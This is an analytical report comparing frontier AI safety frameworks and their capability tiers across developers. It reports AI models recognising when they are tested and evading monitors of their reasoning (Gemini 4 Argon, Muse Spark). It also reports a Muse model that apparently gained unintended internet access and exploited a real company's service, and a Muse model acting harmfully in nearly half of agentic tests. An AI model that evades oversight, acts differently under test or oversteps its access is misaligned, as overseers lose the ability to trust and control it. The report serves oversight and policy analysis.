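4. **Residual risk assessment.** Staff test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low.
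5. **Risk acceptance determination.** An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For misuse, this approval applies only to external release. For ML R&D and misalignment, it also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as having the model build security systems.

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold because it cannot test continuously. In version 1.0, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It also aimed to design the tests so that a model would reach the alert threshold by the time it was a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a CCL. A model that narrowly missed the threshold could therefore be almost at the CCL by the next round of tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy left a larger margin because it called for more frequent tests. From version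 2.0, Google DeepMind gave no figures and said only that it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress was too fast.

The range between an alert threshold and its critical capability level (CCL) works as an unnamed tier. A model in this range gets closer analysis and a response plan, and often extra safeguards. Under the counting rule, the alert threshold is a boundary with a consequence. Including these boundaries would raise the count in version 3.1 from seven named thresholds to as many as twelve.

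Google DeepMind has one more status, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", between the alert threshold and a confirmed CCL. It gives a model this status when the evidence is not enough to exclude that the model has reached a CCL, and applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 in much the same way when it activated ASL-3.

An alert threshold is easier to change than a named tier. If staff conclude that a model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, version 3.1 allows them to update the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test has become too easy to be good evidence of real danger. But it also means that Google DeepMind can respond to a warning by making the next one harder to trigger, and it has not promised to announce such changes.

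The final decision is also flexible. Google DeepMind may count the risk of releasing a model as low if other companies already offer similarly capable models with weak safeguards. It can apply less security than recommended if it judges its protections adequate, for instance because they match those on comparable models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Version 1.0 said that the company would pause release or development, or add further protocols, if a model reached the test thresholds before safeguards were ready. Version 2.0 said that a response plan "may involve" such a pause. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 has an explicit commitment of this kind, although both still require the internal approval before release.

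The framework has also become less clear about who makes the decision. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance but names no council. An analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), notes that the section does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The analysis, which a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in a personal capacity, also criticises the framework for leaving the role of outside experts open.

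### The Tracked Capability Levels

A TCL marks the point at which a model could pose a risk of "significant" but not "severe" harm. Version 3.1 has two TCLs.

- **CBRN uplift TCL.** The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm.
- **Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL.** The model can find out and use details of the setting it runs in, and can get round basic oversight, to the point where Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

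Cybersecurity and harmful manipulation have none, though Google DeepMind says it may add more as its analysis develops.

TCLs and alert thresholds both come before a CCL but serve different purposes. An alert threshold's position depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If the company tested every week, it could put the threshold very close to the CCL. More frequent testing would not move a TCL, because a TCL depends on the harm a model could do.

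| | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Harm concerned | Significant | Severe |
| Alert threshold below it | No | Yes |
| Safeguards and a residual risk assessment | Yes, in proportion to the lower risk | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Recommended security level | None | 2+, 3 or 4 |
| Sharing information with governments | No stated aim | An aim, if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

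A model at the CBRN TCL needs internal approval before general release, as it would at the CCL, but the approval is based on a lighter assessment. At the Stealth TCL, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk of misalignment and consider high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

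The definition of the Stealth TCL repeats instrumental reasoning Level 1 almost word for word. Google DeepMind lowered the threshold's label from "critical" to "tracked" but strengthened the threshold in practice, because the old level had no criteria attached and the new one requires regular assessments.

Google DeepMind published very little about why it introduced TCLs. In a note added to the 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues, it said TCLs would help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The framework adds that significant risks may appear at lower capabilities than the CCLs describe. Neither document explains why the change came in April 2026, or why Google DeepMind set a TCL for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks.

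The redefinition of September 2025 may explain the CBRN threshold. Once Google DeepMind limited its CCLs to the most critical threats, a model could be dangerous in lesser ways without reaching one. The company said at the time that it also applied safeguards below the CCLs, but version 3.0 had no named threshold below them.

Frontier Risk welcomes the TCLs because they introduce assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes severe, and it recommends similar thresholds to other companies. It also sees two problems with the definitions. The CBRN TCL and CCL differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google DeepMind does not explain where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. The Stealth TCL, which Frontier Risk considers arguably the most important to get right, is also vague, and the framework does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

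Clearer wording alone would not solve the CBRN problem. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone, but whether the result is significant or severe depends on an estimate of the harm that would follow. Google DeepMind called its own estimates of harm from such weapons highly uncertain. Two careful teams with identical test results could therefore place the same model on different sides of the threshold.

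The Stealth TCL has another weakness. Google DeepMind can accept the risk at this threshold if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. But a model crosses the threshold partly by being good at recognising its situation, so it may also recognise when somebody is testing its tendencies, which would make the tests less reliable.

### Security Level 2+

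Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs from Level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+". Google DeepMind takes RAND's Level 2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. It gives several examples of what this may include:

- dedicated teams for insider risk, with background checks on staff who have sensitive access
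- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and a response team on duty at all hours

The ML R&D thresholds keep their recommendations of Level 3 and Level 4. The recommendations for the misuse CCLs stay lower because Google DeepMind weighs the damage from a stolen model against how much security would hinder innovation. In cybersecurity, it expects automated defence to offset some of the harm. Manipulation would cause harm more slowly, which gives society time to respond. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft.

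That last argument also supported Level 2 in version 3.0, so it doesn't explain why the company now wants protection against stronger thieves. Frontier Risk suggests this protection is valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious threat to AI companies. Anthropic had moved the other way in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard.

Level 2+ is still a recommendation for the whole field, and the exceptions for "adequate" security apply to it. Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed the recommended level. It also says the recommendations will have limited social value unless every frontier developer follows them.

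### Which thresholds have Gemini models reached?

Gemini models first entered the unnamed tier in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, but Google DeepMind confirmed that neither had reached the CCL. Deep Think also passed the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. The company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL, but later concluded that it had not.

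In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, but it passed the cyber alert threshold after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older set. That set could measure almost no further improvement. On a newer set, the model solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish.

Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds in the other domains. Its report found the model more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges in the misalignment tests.

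Deep Think had passed the CBRN alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google DeepMind had redefined the CCL in between. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and about as well on a virology troubleshooting test. Google DeepMind said the new definition was better calibrated to real-world harm.

Outside testing gives that claim some support. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but it gave little help to people with less training and sometimes made them do worse. So the model's high scores on biology questions didn't mean it could help novices much. Still, a reader who compared only the alert results would have thought the newer model was less capable in biology.

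Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro, but it too reached the alert threshold and not the CCL, according to its model card as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Cybersecurity has therefore been the domain where Gemini models most consistently came close to a CCL, and it has no TCL.

Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July 2026, and the company applied that version's new thresholds to Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the CBRN CCL and the CBRN TCL separately. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. This is weaker than a finding that Argon had crossed them, but under the approach Google DeepMind described in 2025, a CCL that it cannot rule out still calls for safeguards.

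Google released Argon in stages. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), trusted cyber defenders received it first, in a version without the usual cyber guardrails. Google was strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse before the broad release. Version 3.1 allows a staged release because the residual risk assessment includes the size of the release, so the same model may be acceptable for a small group of defenders but not yet for the public.

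Evidence about Argon also bears on the decision to drop instrumental reasoning Level 2. That level described a model that might significantly undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said a model would reach this level once automated monitoring was no longer adequate. Google now relies on monitors that watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers. He also reports that it recognises tests much more often than earlier models did.

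The loss of performance may mean that monitoring still works where it matters most, so Argon would not necessarily have reached Level 2. But version 3.1 has no threshold at which monitoring stops being enough, so if a later model could evade its monitors without losing performance, Google would have to notice this in a periodic risk assessment.

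## What do Meta's moderate, high and critical tiers measure?

Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse models, rates a model by how much it would help bring about a named catastrophe. Its framework has had three tiers, Moderate, High and Critical, since February 2025. In April 2026 Meta rewrote the definitions and changed the name "moderate" to "moderate or lower". A model can now be rated Critical because it becomes dangerous before release, even if it would help an attacker no more than a High model would.

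### From a catastrophe to a tier

Meta (2025) called this approach "outcomes-led" in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*. It argued that thresholds tied to outcomes should last longer, because abilities change as the technology develops while the outcomes people want to prevent stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid rating a model as dangerous merely for having an ability with both good and harmful uses.

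An outcome had to meet four criteria. Meta had to be able to describe and simulate a path to it, and the harm had to be catastrophic. People must also be unable to cause it with existing tools at the same scale or cost, and the damage had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Six outcomes in two domains met the criteria:

- Cyber 1: an automated break-in, from start to finish, at a large organisation that follows best security practice
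- Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
- Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from large-scale scams
- CB 1: the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill
- CB 2: the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, to highly skilled people
- CB 3: the development of high-impact biological weapons with new properties by highly skilled people

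These numbers don't match Anthropic's, whose CB-2 threshold covers the new weapons that Meta puts in CB 3.

For each outcome, Meta wrote threat scenarios describing how people might use a model to cause it. In one scenario for CB 1, a small cell with low or moderate skill learns enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Meta then listed the abilities a model would need for this, such as PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts.

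Meta would first test for those abilities. Training could continue if the model was weak in them, but if it was strong, Meta would run further tests, such as an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. A model that made the cell significantly better at key tasks, but still left it unable to carry out the scenario, would be High. If the cell could succeed only with this model, and no safeguards could reduce the risk in the planned release, the model would be Critical. No fixed score separated the tiers because, as Meta explained in a footnote, testing methods could not yet produce definitive numbers for uplift. Senior staff would therefore approve the final judgement.

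### Three names, two boundaries

| Tier in version 1.1 | Definition | Access and security | Development and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards any threat scenario | Depends on how Meta releases the model | Release |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable any scenario | Core research team only, with protection against hacking and theft | Do not release; add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate |
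| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one scenario, and safeguards cannot reduce the risk in the planned use | A few experts only, with protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Stop development until Meta has identified adequate safeguards |

Moderate covers everything below High, so every model falls in a named tier, and the three tiers have two boundaries between them. Crossing the first, into High, blocks release, and crossing the second, into Critical, halts development. One threat scenario is enough to raise the whole model's tier, but Meta tests the domains separately and now reports a rating for each. In 2025 there were two domains with two boundaries each, which made four thresholds.

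The upper boundary was very hard to cross. Under Meta's definition, a model "uniquely enabled" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be Critical, because an attacker without access to one could use the other.

Meta could also move the boundary of the Critical tier after a model had crossed it. Each threat scenario covered only one essential part of the path to an outcome, so the company would pause development and look for other barriers. If a model enabled a group to make a weapon but not to use it effectively, Meta could add a scenario for the remaining step, test the model again and move it down to High. This is reasonable if the remaining step really is a barrier, but it gave Meta a reason to look for barriers just when a Critical rating would have been most inconvenient.

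### The definitions of April 2026

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated April 7, 2026. It assigns a tier before safeguards, which Meta calls mitigations.

| Tier in version 2 | Definition | Access and security | Development and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Depends on how Meta releases the model | Deploy |
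| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Heightened access controls and protection against theft | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot reduce the risk | Heightened access controls, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Deploy on the same condition as High; develop further only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

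To "substantially contribute", a model must be "a material factor" in an outcome, a much lower bar than being indispensable. Meta made a matching change to its criteria for outcomes, which now count a harm as new if people could not cause it without general-purpose AI. Version 1.1 compared the harm with all existing tools. A scenario can therefore stay in the framework even after competitors' models have made it possible, which reduces the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. The problem partly remains, because Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing AI models.

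"Substantially contribute" is now the main standard for both High and Critical. According to the change log, it replaced "uniquely enable" in both tiers, but only Critical had used that phrase. High had depended on "significant uplift". Neither "significant uplift" nor "substantially contribute" has a number attached, so it is unclear whether the threshold for High moved up or down. High now includes models that uniquely enable a scenario when safeguards can reduce the risk. Version 1.1 had handled this case inconsistently, and such models fitted neither High nor Critical in the 2025 table.

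The line between High and Critical changed more. A model can still be rated Critical under the 2025 definition, but Meta added a second definition for models that could contribute to a scenario while still in development. For chemistry and biology, Meta's examples of how this could happen are theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own autonomy. Because the second definition depends on when the danger begins, a model can be Critical without helping an attacker any more than a High model does.

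### Did Meta drop its promise to stop?

The change log records that Critical went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The earlier bans were conditional. Under version 1.1, Meta was to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, the tier at which it could release models, and it could resume work on a Critical model once it had identified adequate safeguards.

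In one stricter passage of version 2, Meta says it will continue developing a Critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But its table requires only undefined "acceptable levels" of risk. Meta also removed its explicit promise to pause while it investigates. The newer condition implies a pause whenever safeguards aren't ready, but the old promise left Meta less room to argue that its existing safeguards were good enough, because it had to stop before investigating.

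The security duties became less specific. Meta no longer limits access to High models to a core research team, or access to Critical models to a few experts, and promises only "heightened access controls". In both versions, the clause about what is commercially practicable applies only to Critical models, so Meta's promise is more qualified for the most dangerous models.

### New outcomes and a third domain

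Every tier depends on the outcomes, so Meta also moved the tier boundaries by rewriting them. Cyber 1 now concerns targets with typical defences, which are easier to break into than the best-practice defences specified in 2025. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. CB 2 now includes chemical weapons.

Version 2 adds a third domain, loss of control, with two outcomes: Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor its behaviour in operation. Neither outcome is itself a catastrophe, but Meta explained that many paths to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls, and that it can test those controls even though it may be unable to foresee the eventual harm. The second outcome resembles the threshold for evading monitors that Google DeepMind dropped the same month.

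Meta first tests whether a model reaches a "capability checkpoint" in this domain, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. A model that passes a checkpoint faces harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer or getting past a monitoring system undetected. Meta lists other dangers as "emerging" and sets no tiers for them, including nuclear and radiological weapons, drone swarms, and an AI escaping its developer's systems.

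| Version | Named tiers | Boundaries per domain | Boundaries with a consequence, per domain | Domains | Thresholds summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (February 2025) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 (April 2026) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The two extra thresholds both come from loss of control. This count excludes the checkpoints and similar screening tests, although passing one obliges Meta to do more testing. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds were excluded in the same way. The new route to Critical and the rewritten outcomes moved the boundaries but did not change the number of tier names or boundaries in any domain.

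Meta has said little about why it redefined the tiers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post dated one day after the framework, calls the new version "more rigorous" and says it broadens the risks covered and strengthens decisions about deployment. It also links the work on loss of control to the greater autonomy of advanced models. It doesn't explain why Meta replaced "uniquely enable" or removed "Stop". Meta promised in version 2 to justify each modification in its change log, but the log only lists the changes.

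### Muse Spark's two ratings

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and said it had evaluated the model under the updated framework (Fortune, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, rates the model High in chemistry and biology before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta judged the risk moderate or lower in cybersecurity and loss of control.

The High rating was partly a precaution. Meta wrote that it could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially contribute to a threat scenario if released without safeguards. The model did much better than human experts on some questions about biology and laboratory troubleshooting, and did well on tests of weapons-specific tasks. It scored 49.7% on a virology troubleshooting test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and almost twice the score of Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick.

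Muse Spark can occupy two tiers because the first rating applies to the unprotected model and the second to Meta's product, which refuses dangerous requests and monitors for persistent misuse. The product refused 98% of requests on BioTIER, a set of questions about biological weapons. OpenAI similarly scored its models before and after safeguards until 2025. Readers can compare the two ratings to see how much depends on the safeguards, since a thief who copied the weights would have the High model without the product's monitoring.

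The rating also depends on how Meta releases the model. At first, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's own products, so the company concentrated on CB 1 and CB 2 and postponed a full assessment of CB 3, although it believed the model might pose similar risks there. The delay could not have lowered the first rating, because one scenario is enough for High. But Meta declared the residual risk moderate or lower before fully assessing CB 3, one of its three weapons outcomes.

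The loss of control rating has a different weakness. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had tested. Meta's follow-up found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of those 3 tested dangerous abilities. In one of Meta's loss of control scenarios, test results consistently fail to predict how a model behaves after release. Three of 20 is well short of consistent, but the scenario is harder to rule out when a model recognises tests.

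### Later Muse models

Meta has published two further reports on the Muse Spark family. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the successor, which Meta also offered to outside developers.

| Model and date of report | Chemistry and biology, before safeguards | Cybersecurity, before safeguards | Loss of control | All domains, after safeguards |
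|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 28 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June 3 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 9 | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Under version 2, Meta's cybersecurity testing starts with simple hacking challenges, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category within those attempts, Meta provisionally treats it as High and runs harder tests. This screen is sensitive because a model with only about a 13% chance of solving each challenge in a single attempt would be expected to solve 75% of them in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

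Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, on its first attempt, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9%. But Muse Spark 1.1 scored only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, a harder test, where GPT-5.5 scored 26%. That low score could still be consistent with a High rating. Version 2 calls for "reliable and consistent success" on realistic challenges, but its example for Cyber 1 is a single undetected break-in to a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, so a model could meet the example while failing nine times out of ten. In its report, Meta also alternates between saying that it could not rule out High and saying that the model had demonstrated High capabilities, which are different findings.

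Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download. A copy of the model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates it moderate or lower in chemistry and biology. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

An open release of Muse Spark 1.2 would be harder to justify if the model is as capable in biology as Muse Spark 1.1. Safeguards reduced Muse Spark 1.1 to "moderate or lower", but they would be poor evidence for the same rating on an open model, because users who have the weights can remove the safeguards. Version 2 of Meta's framework requires the company to consider such users before an open release.

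### Are the outcomes too extreme and the duties too loose?

One objection to an outcome threshold is that nothing happens until a model is close to causing a disaster. This objection fits the Critical tier in the 2025 text, which required a model to be indispensable to a scenario. It is weaker against version 2, because the first model Meta assessed under that version was High in one domain. Its successor may have been High in two, although the successor did far worse than a competitor on a hard cyber test. The criteria still exclude harms that build up gradually or that people can partly repair, which Meta says it deals with outside the framework.

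The complaint about loose duties holds up better. Meta gives some numbers for acceptable risk, which is more than most of its wording offers, but they are lenient:

- On BioTIER, a protected model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Up to three in five dangerous requests could therefore succeed when a user tries to defeat the safeguards.
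- On a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, called Agentic Misalignment, a model may act harmfully in up to 50% of cases. Muse Spark did so in 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may revise them. It published the 50% limit the same day it launched a model that narrowly met that limit, so readers can't tell whether Meta chose it before seeing the result. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1% on the same test, and both models far exceeded the 80% requirement for refusals. Meta has been stricter in practice than its published limits require, but a much less careful release could also meet them.

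Meta specifies the result that safeguards must achieve, because the remaining risk has to match a defined tier. OpenAI gave up a comparable target when it replaced its Medium score with "sufficiently minimize". But the benefit of a defined tier depends on who applies the definition. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the tier, and either of them can approve the release, with no outside agreement required for the tier or the release.

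In August 2026, a Meta model reportedly gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation and exploited a flaw in a real company's service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta still lists loss of containment as an emerging danger, so an escape of this kind would not by itself raise a model's tier for loss of control. Meta's framework commits it to updating a model's safety report after a "major incident", but does not define the term.

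## How do the counts compare across developers when counted the same way?

In December 2025 METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the documents it compared. Where a count is possible, the current frameworks have between two and nine thresholds. OpenAI names two tiers, Meta three and Microsoft four, but each company's framework has six boundaries that change what the company must do.

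### One threshold in each domain

Amazon has the simplest design. It sets one "Critical Capability Threshold" in each of three domains:

- CBRN weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and use a weapon.
- Cyberattacks: the model lets a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate knowledge of the field, discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them.
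- AI research: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

To classify a model, Amazon first estimates its maximum capabilities using automated benchmarks, expert testers and uplift studies. A model below all three thresholds needs no extra safeguards under the framework. If a model reaches one, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards, and they review the test results before deciding whether to release the model. Amazon promises not to release a model until its safeguards are adequate, but METR did not find a matching promise to stop developing it.

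Amazon followed this process for its Nova Premier model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* reports that the company tested the model in all three domains and judged it safe to release. As with OpenAI's two tiers, the rating does not show how close the model came to a threshold.

Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, also has one threshold in each of four domains: cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication and biological weapons. It calls its thresholds illustrative, but some of those METR quotes are unusually specific. A model would cross the cyber threshold, for example, if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws by a factor of ten, or if it gave a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

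### One named scale for all domains

Microsoft applies the same four names (low, medium, high and critical) in every domain where it has set thresholds. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which dates from February 2026, defines the four tiers for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft places a model in five steps:

1. It tests the model on difficult general benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, planning and software engineering. It chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room for a stronger model to stand out. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to the next step.
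2. It assesses the dangerous abilities directly. Testers may train the model further or give it tools to bring out its full ability, and Microsoft considers how much the model adds to what is already available.
3. It rates the unprotected model in each domain.
4. It applies the duties for that rating. A low or medium model can go out under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules. A high model needs further review, safeguards, and security against most cybercrime groups and insiders. A critical model needs the same review and safeguards, plus the highest level of security.
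5. It tests the protected model again. The model must now come out as low or medium, and if Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment.

Microsoft would rate a model medium if it helped people with PhDs in biology make a known weapon but gave little help to anyone else. It would rate the model high if it gave meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science degree, and critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for someone with few skills.

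OpenAI used almost the same structure as Microsoft until April 2025, when it dropped the boundary between low and medium risk because the boundary had no consequence. Microsoft's boundary has no consequence either, and Microsoft has not explained why it keeps the distinction.

Microsoft has only partly defined what changes when a model's rating rises from high to critical. It expects critical models to need measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but says security practices still need to mature.

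Microsoft's count of tiers and thresholds did not change between its first framework (2025) and the 2026 version, although it added two domains to the original three, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft cited the European Code of Practice and new laws in California and New York as the reason for the update. Neither new domain has tiers yet because Microsoft is still researching how to test for these risks and how much risk to accept. The European Code asks signatories to define tiers for every systemic risk they identify.

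Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses two lines to divide risk into three zones. The yellow line gives an early warning, and the red line marks unacceptable risk. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, must strengthen safeguards and control the release in the yellow zone, and must suspend development or deployment in the red zone.

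Few Chinese developers have published anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares eight companies but lists no framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had promised one at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai.

### Scores and test limits

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, has the most named tiers of any company here, with five "model risk" scores from MR1 to MR5. It rates a product on three criteria and takes the highest score (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*).

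| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment | Manufacturing, finance, education | Healthcare, transport, politics | Defence and security | None listed |
| Abilities | Object detection, translation | Text generation, speech synthesis | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Biometric identification, many distinct abilities | Many undefined abilities |
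| Autonomy | Answers queries only | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent without user approval |
| What NVIDIA must do | Document test results | Document test results | Document results and safeguards, and review them periodically | Complete a detailed risk assessment; head of the business unit approves | Complete a detailed risk assessment; independent committee approves |

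For example, if a bank (MR2) used a text generator (MR2) that acts autonomously under human oversight (MR4), the system would be MR4 overall. Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score. The vision system of a self-driving vehicle stays at MR3 even if it never makes a mistake. But NVIDIA can lower a score by restricting what the product does, so the bank's text generator would fall to MR2 if it only answered queries.

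NVIDIA also scores each hazard from 1 to 64, by multiplying its likelihood, severity and "observability":

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with 2 the worst. A hazard that is frequent, permanent, sudden, hidden and random therefore scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Engineers score a hazard before and after adding controls to see how much they help. In NVIDIA's sample entry for disinformation, filters, usage limits and watermarks reduce the score from 49 to 5. The formula can't produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the entry is best read as an illustration of the format.

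xAI, the developer of Grok, used limits on test results instead of tiers. xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and planned to update it within three months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out in August. It set two conditions for releasing a model, which xAI kept in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
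- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

These limits are much easier to check than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", if xAI publishes the results. But the first limit measures how well the product refuses rather than what the model can do. A model with the knowledge to make a dozen weapons would pass if its filters worked, and so would a far more capable successor with the same filters. The second limit was also very lenient, since a model could qualify while lying in 49% of cases.

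The current version, which took effect on June 30, 2026, no longer has either limit. xAI (2026) did not explain why, although it had earlier planned to add more. The framework now covers four domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but the framework doesn't list these tiers. The phrase probably comes from the European Code, which xAI cites, and the company may have defined the tiers in an unpublished document.

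The new version is stronger in that xAI now promises to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, whereas the old limits applied only to release. xAI also takes cyberattacks more seriously. In December it relied on training its models to refuse, because outside testers had found them less able than a human professional. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring. However, outsiders can no longer check xAI's decision against a number, at a time when the company sees more danger.

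### Separate scales for abilities and safeguards

Google DeepMind uses a separate scale for security, so it can recommend Level 4 for a model that fully automates AI research but only Level 2+ for one that reaches the cyber CCL. With one shared scale, the company would have to call the research ability "critical" and the cyber ability "high" to express the same difference.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has one capability threshold for biological threats and one for cyberattacks. It also has four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security safeguards. These levels don't add to its count of thresholds, because a model moves to a higher level as a result of crossing a threshold.

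### The counts

The table applies the counting rule to each company's latest framework. "Summed" means added over all domains.

| Developer | What it grades | Named tiers | Boundaries per domain | Boundaries with a consequence, summed | Thresholds, summed | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability, and for sabotage also how people use the model | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | July 2026 |
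| OpenAI | Capability | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Capability and the expected harm | 2 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 7 | April 2026 |
| Meta | Contribution to a named outcome | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | April 2026 |
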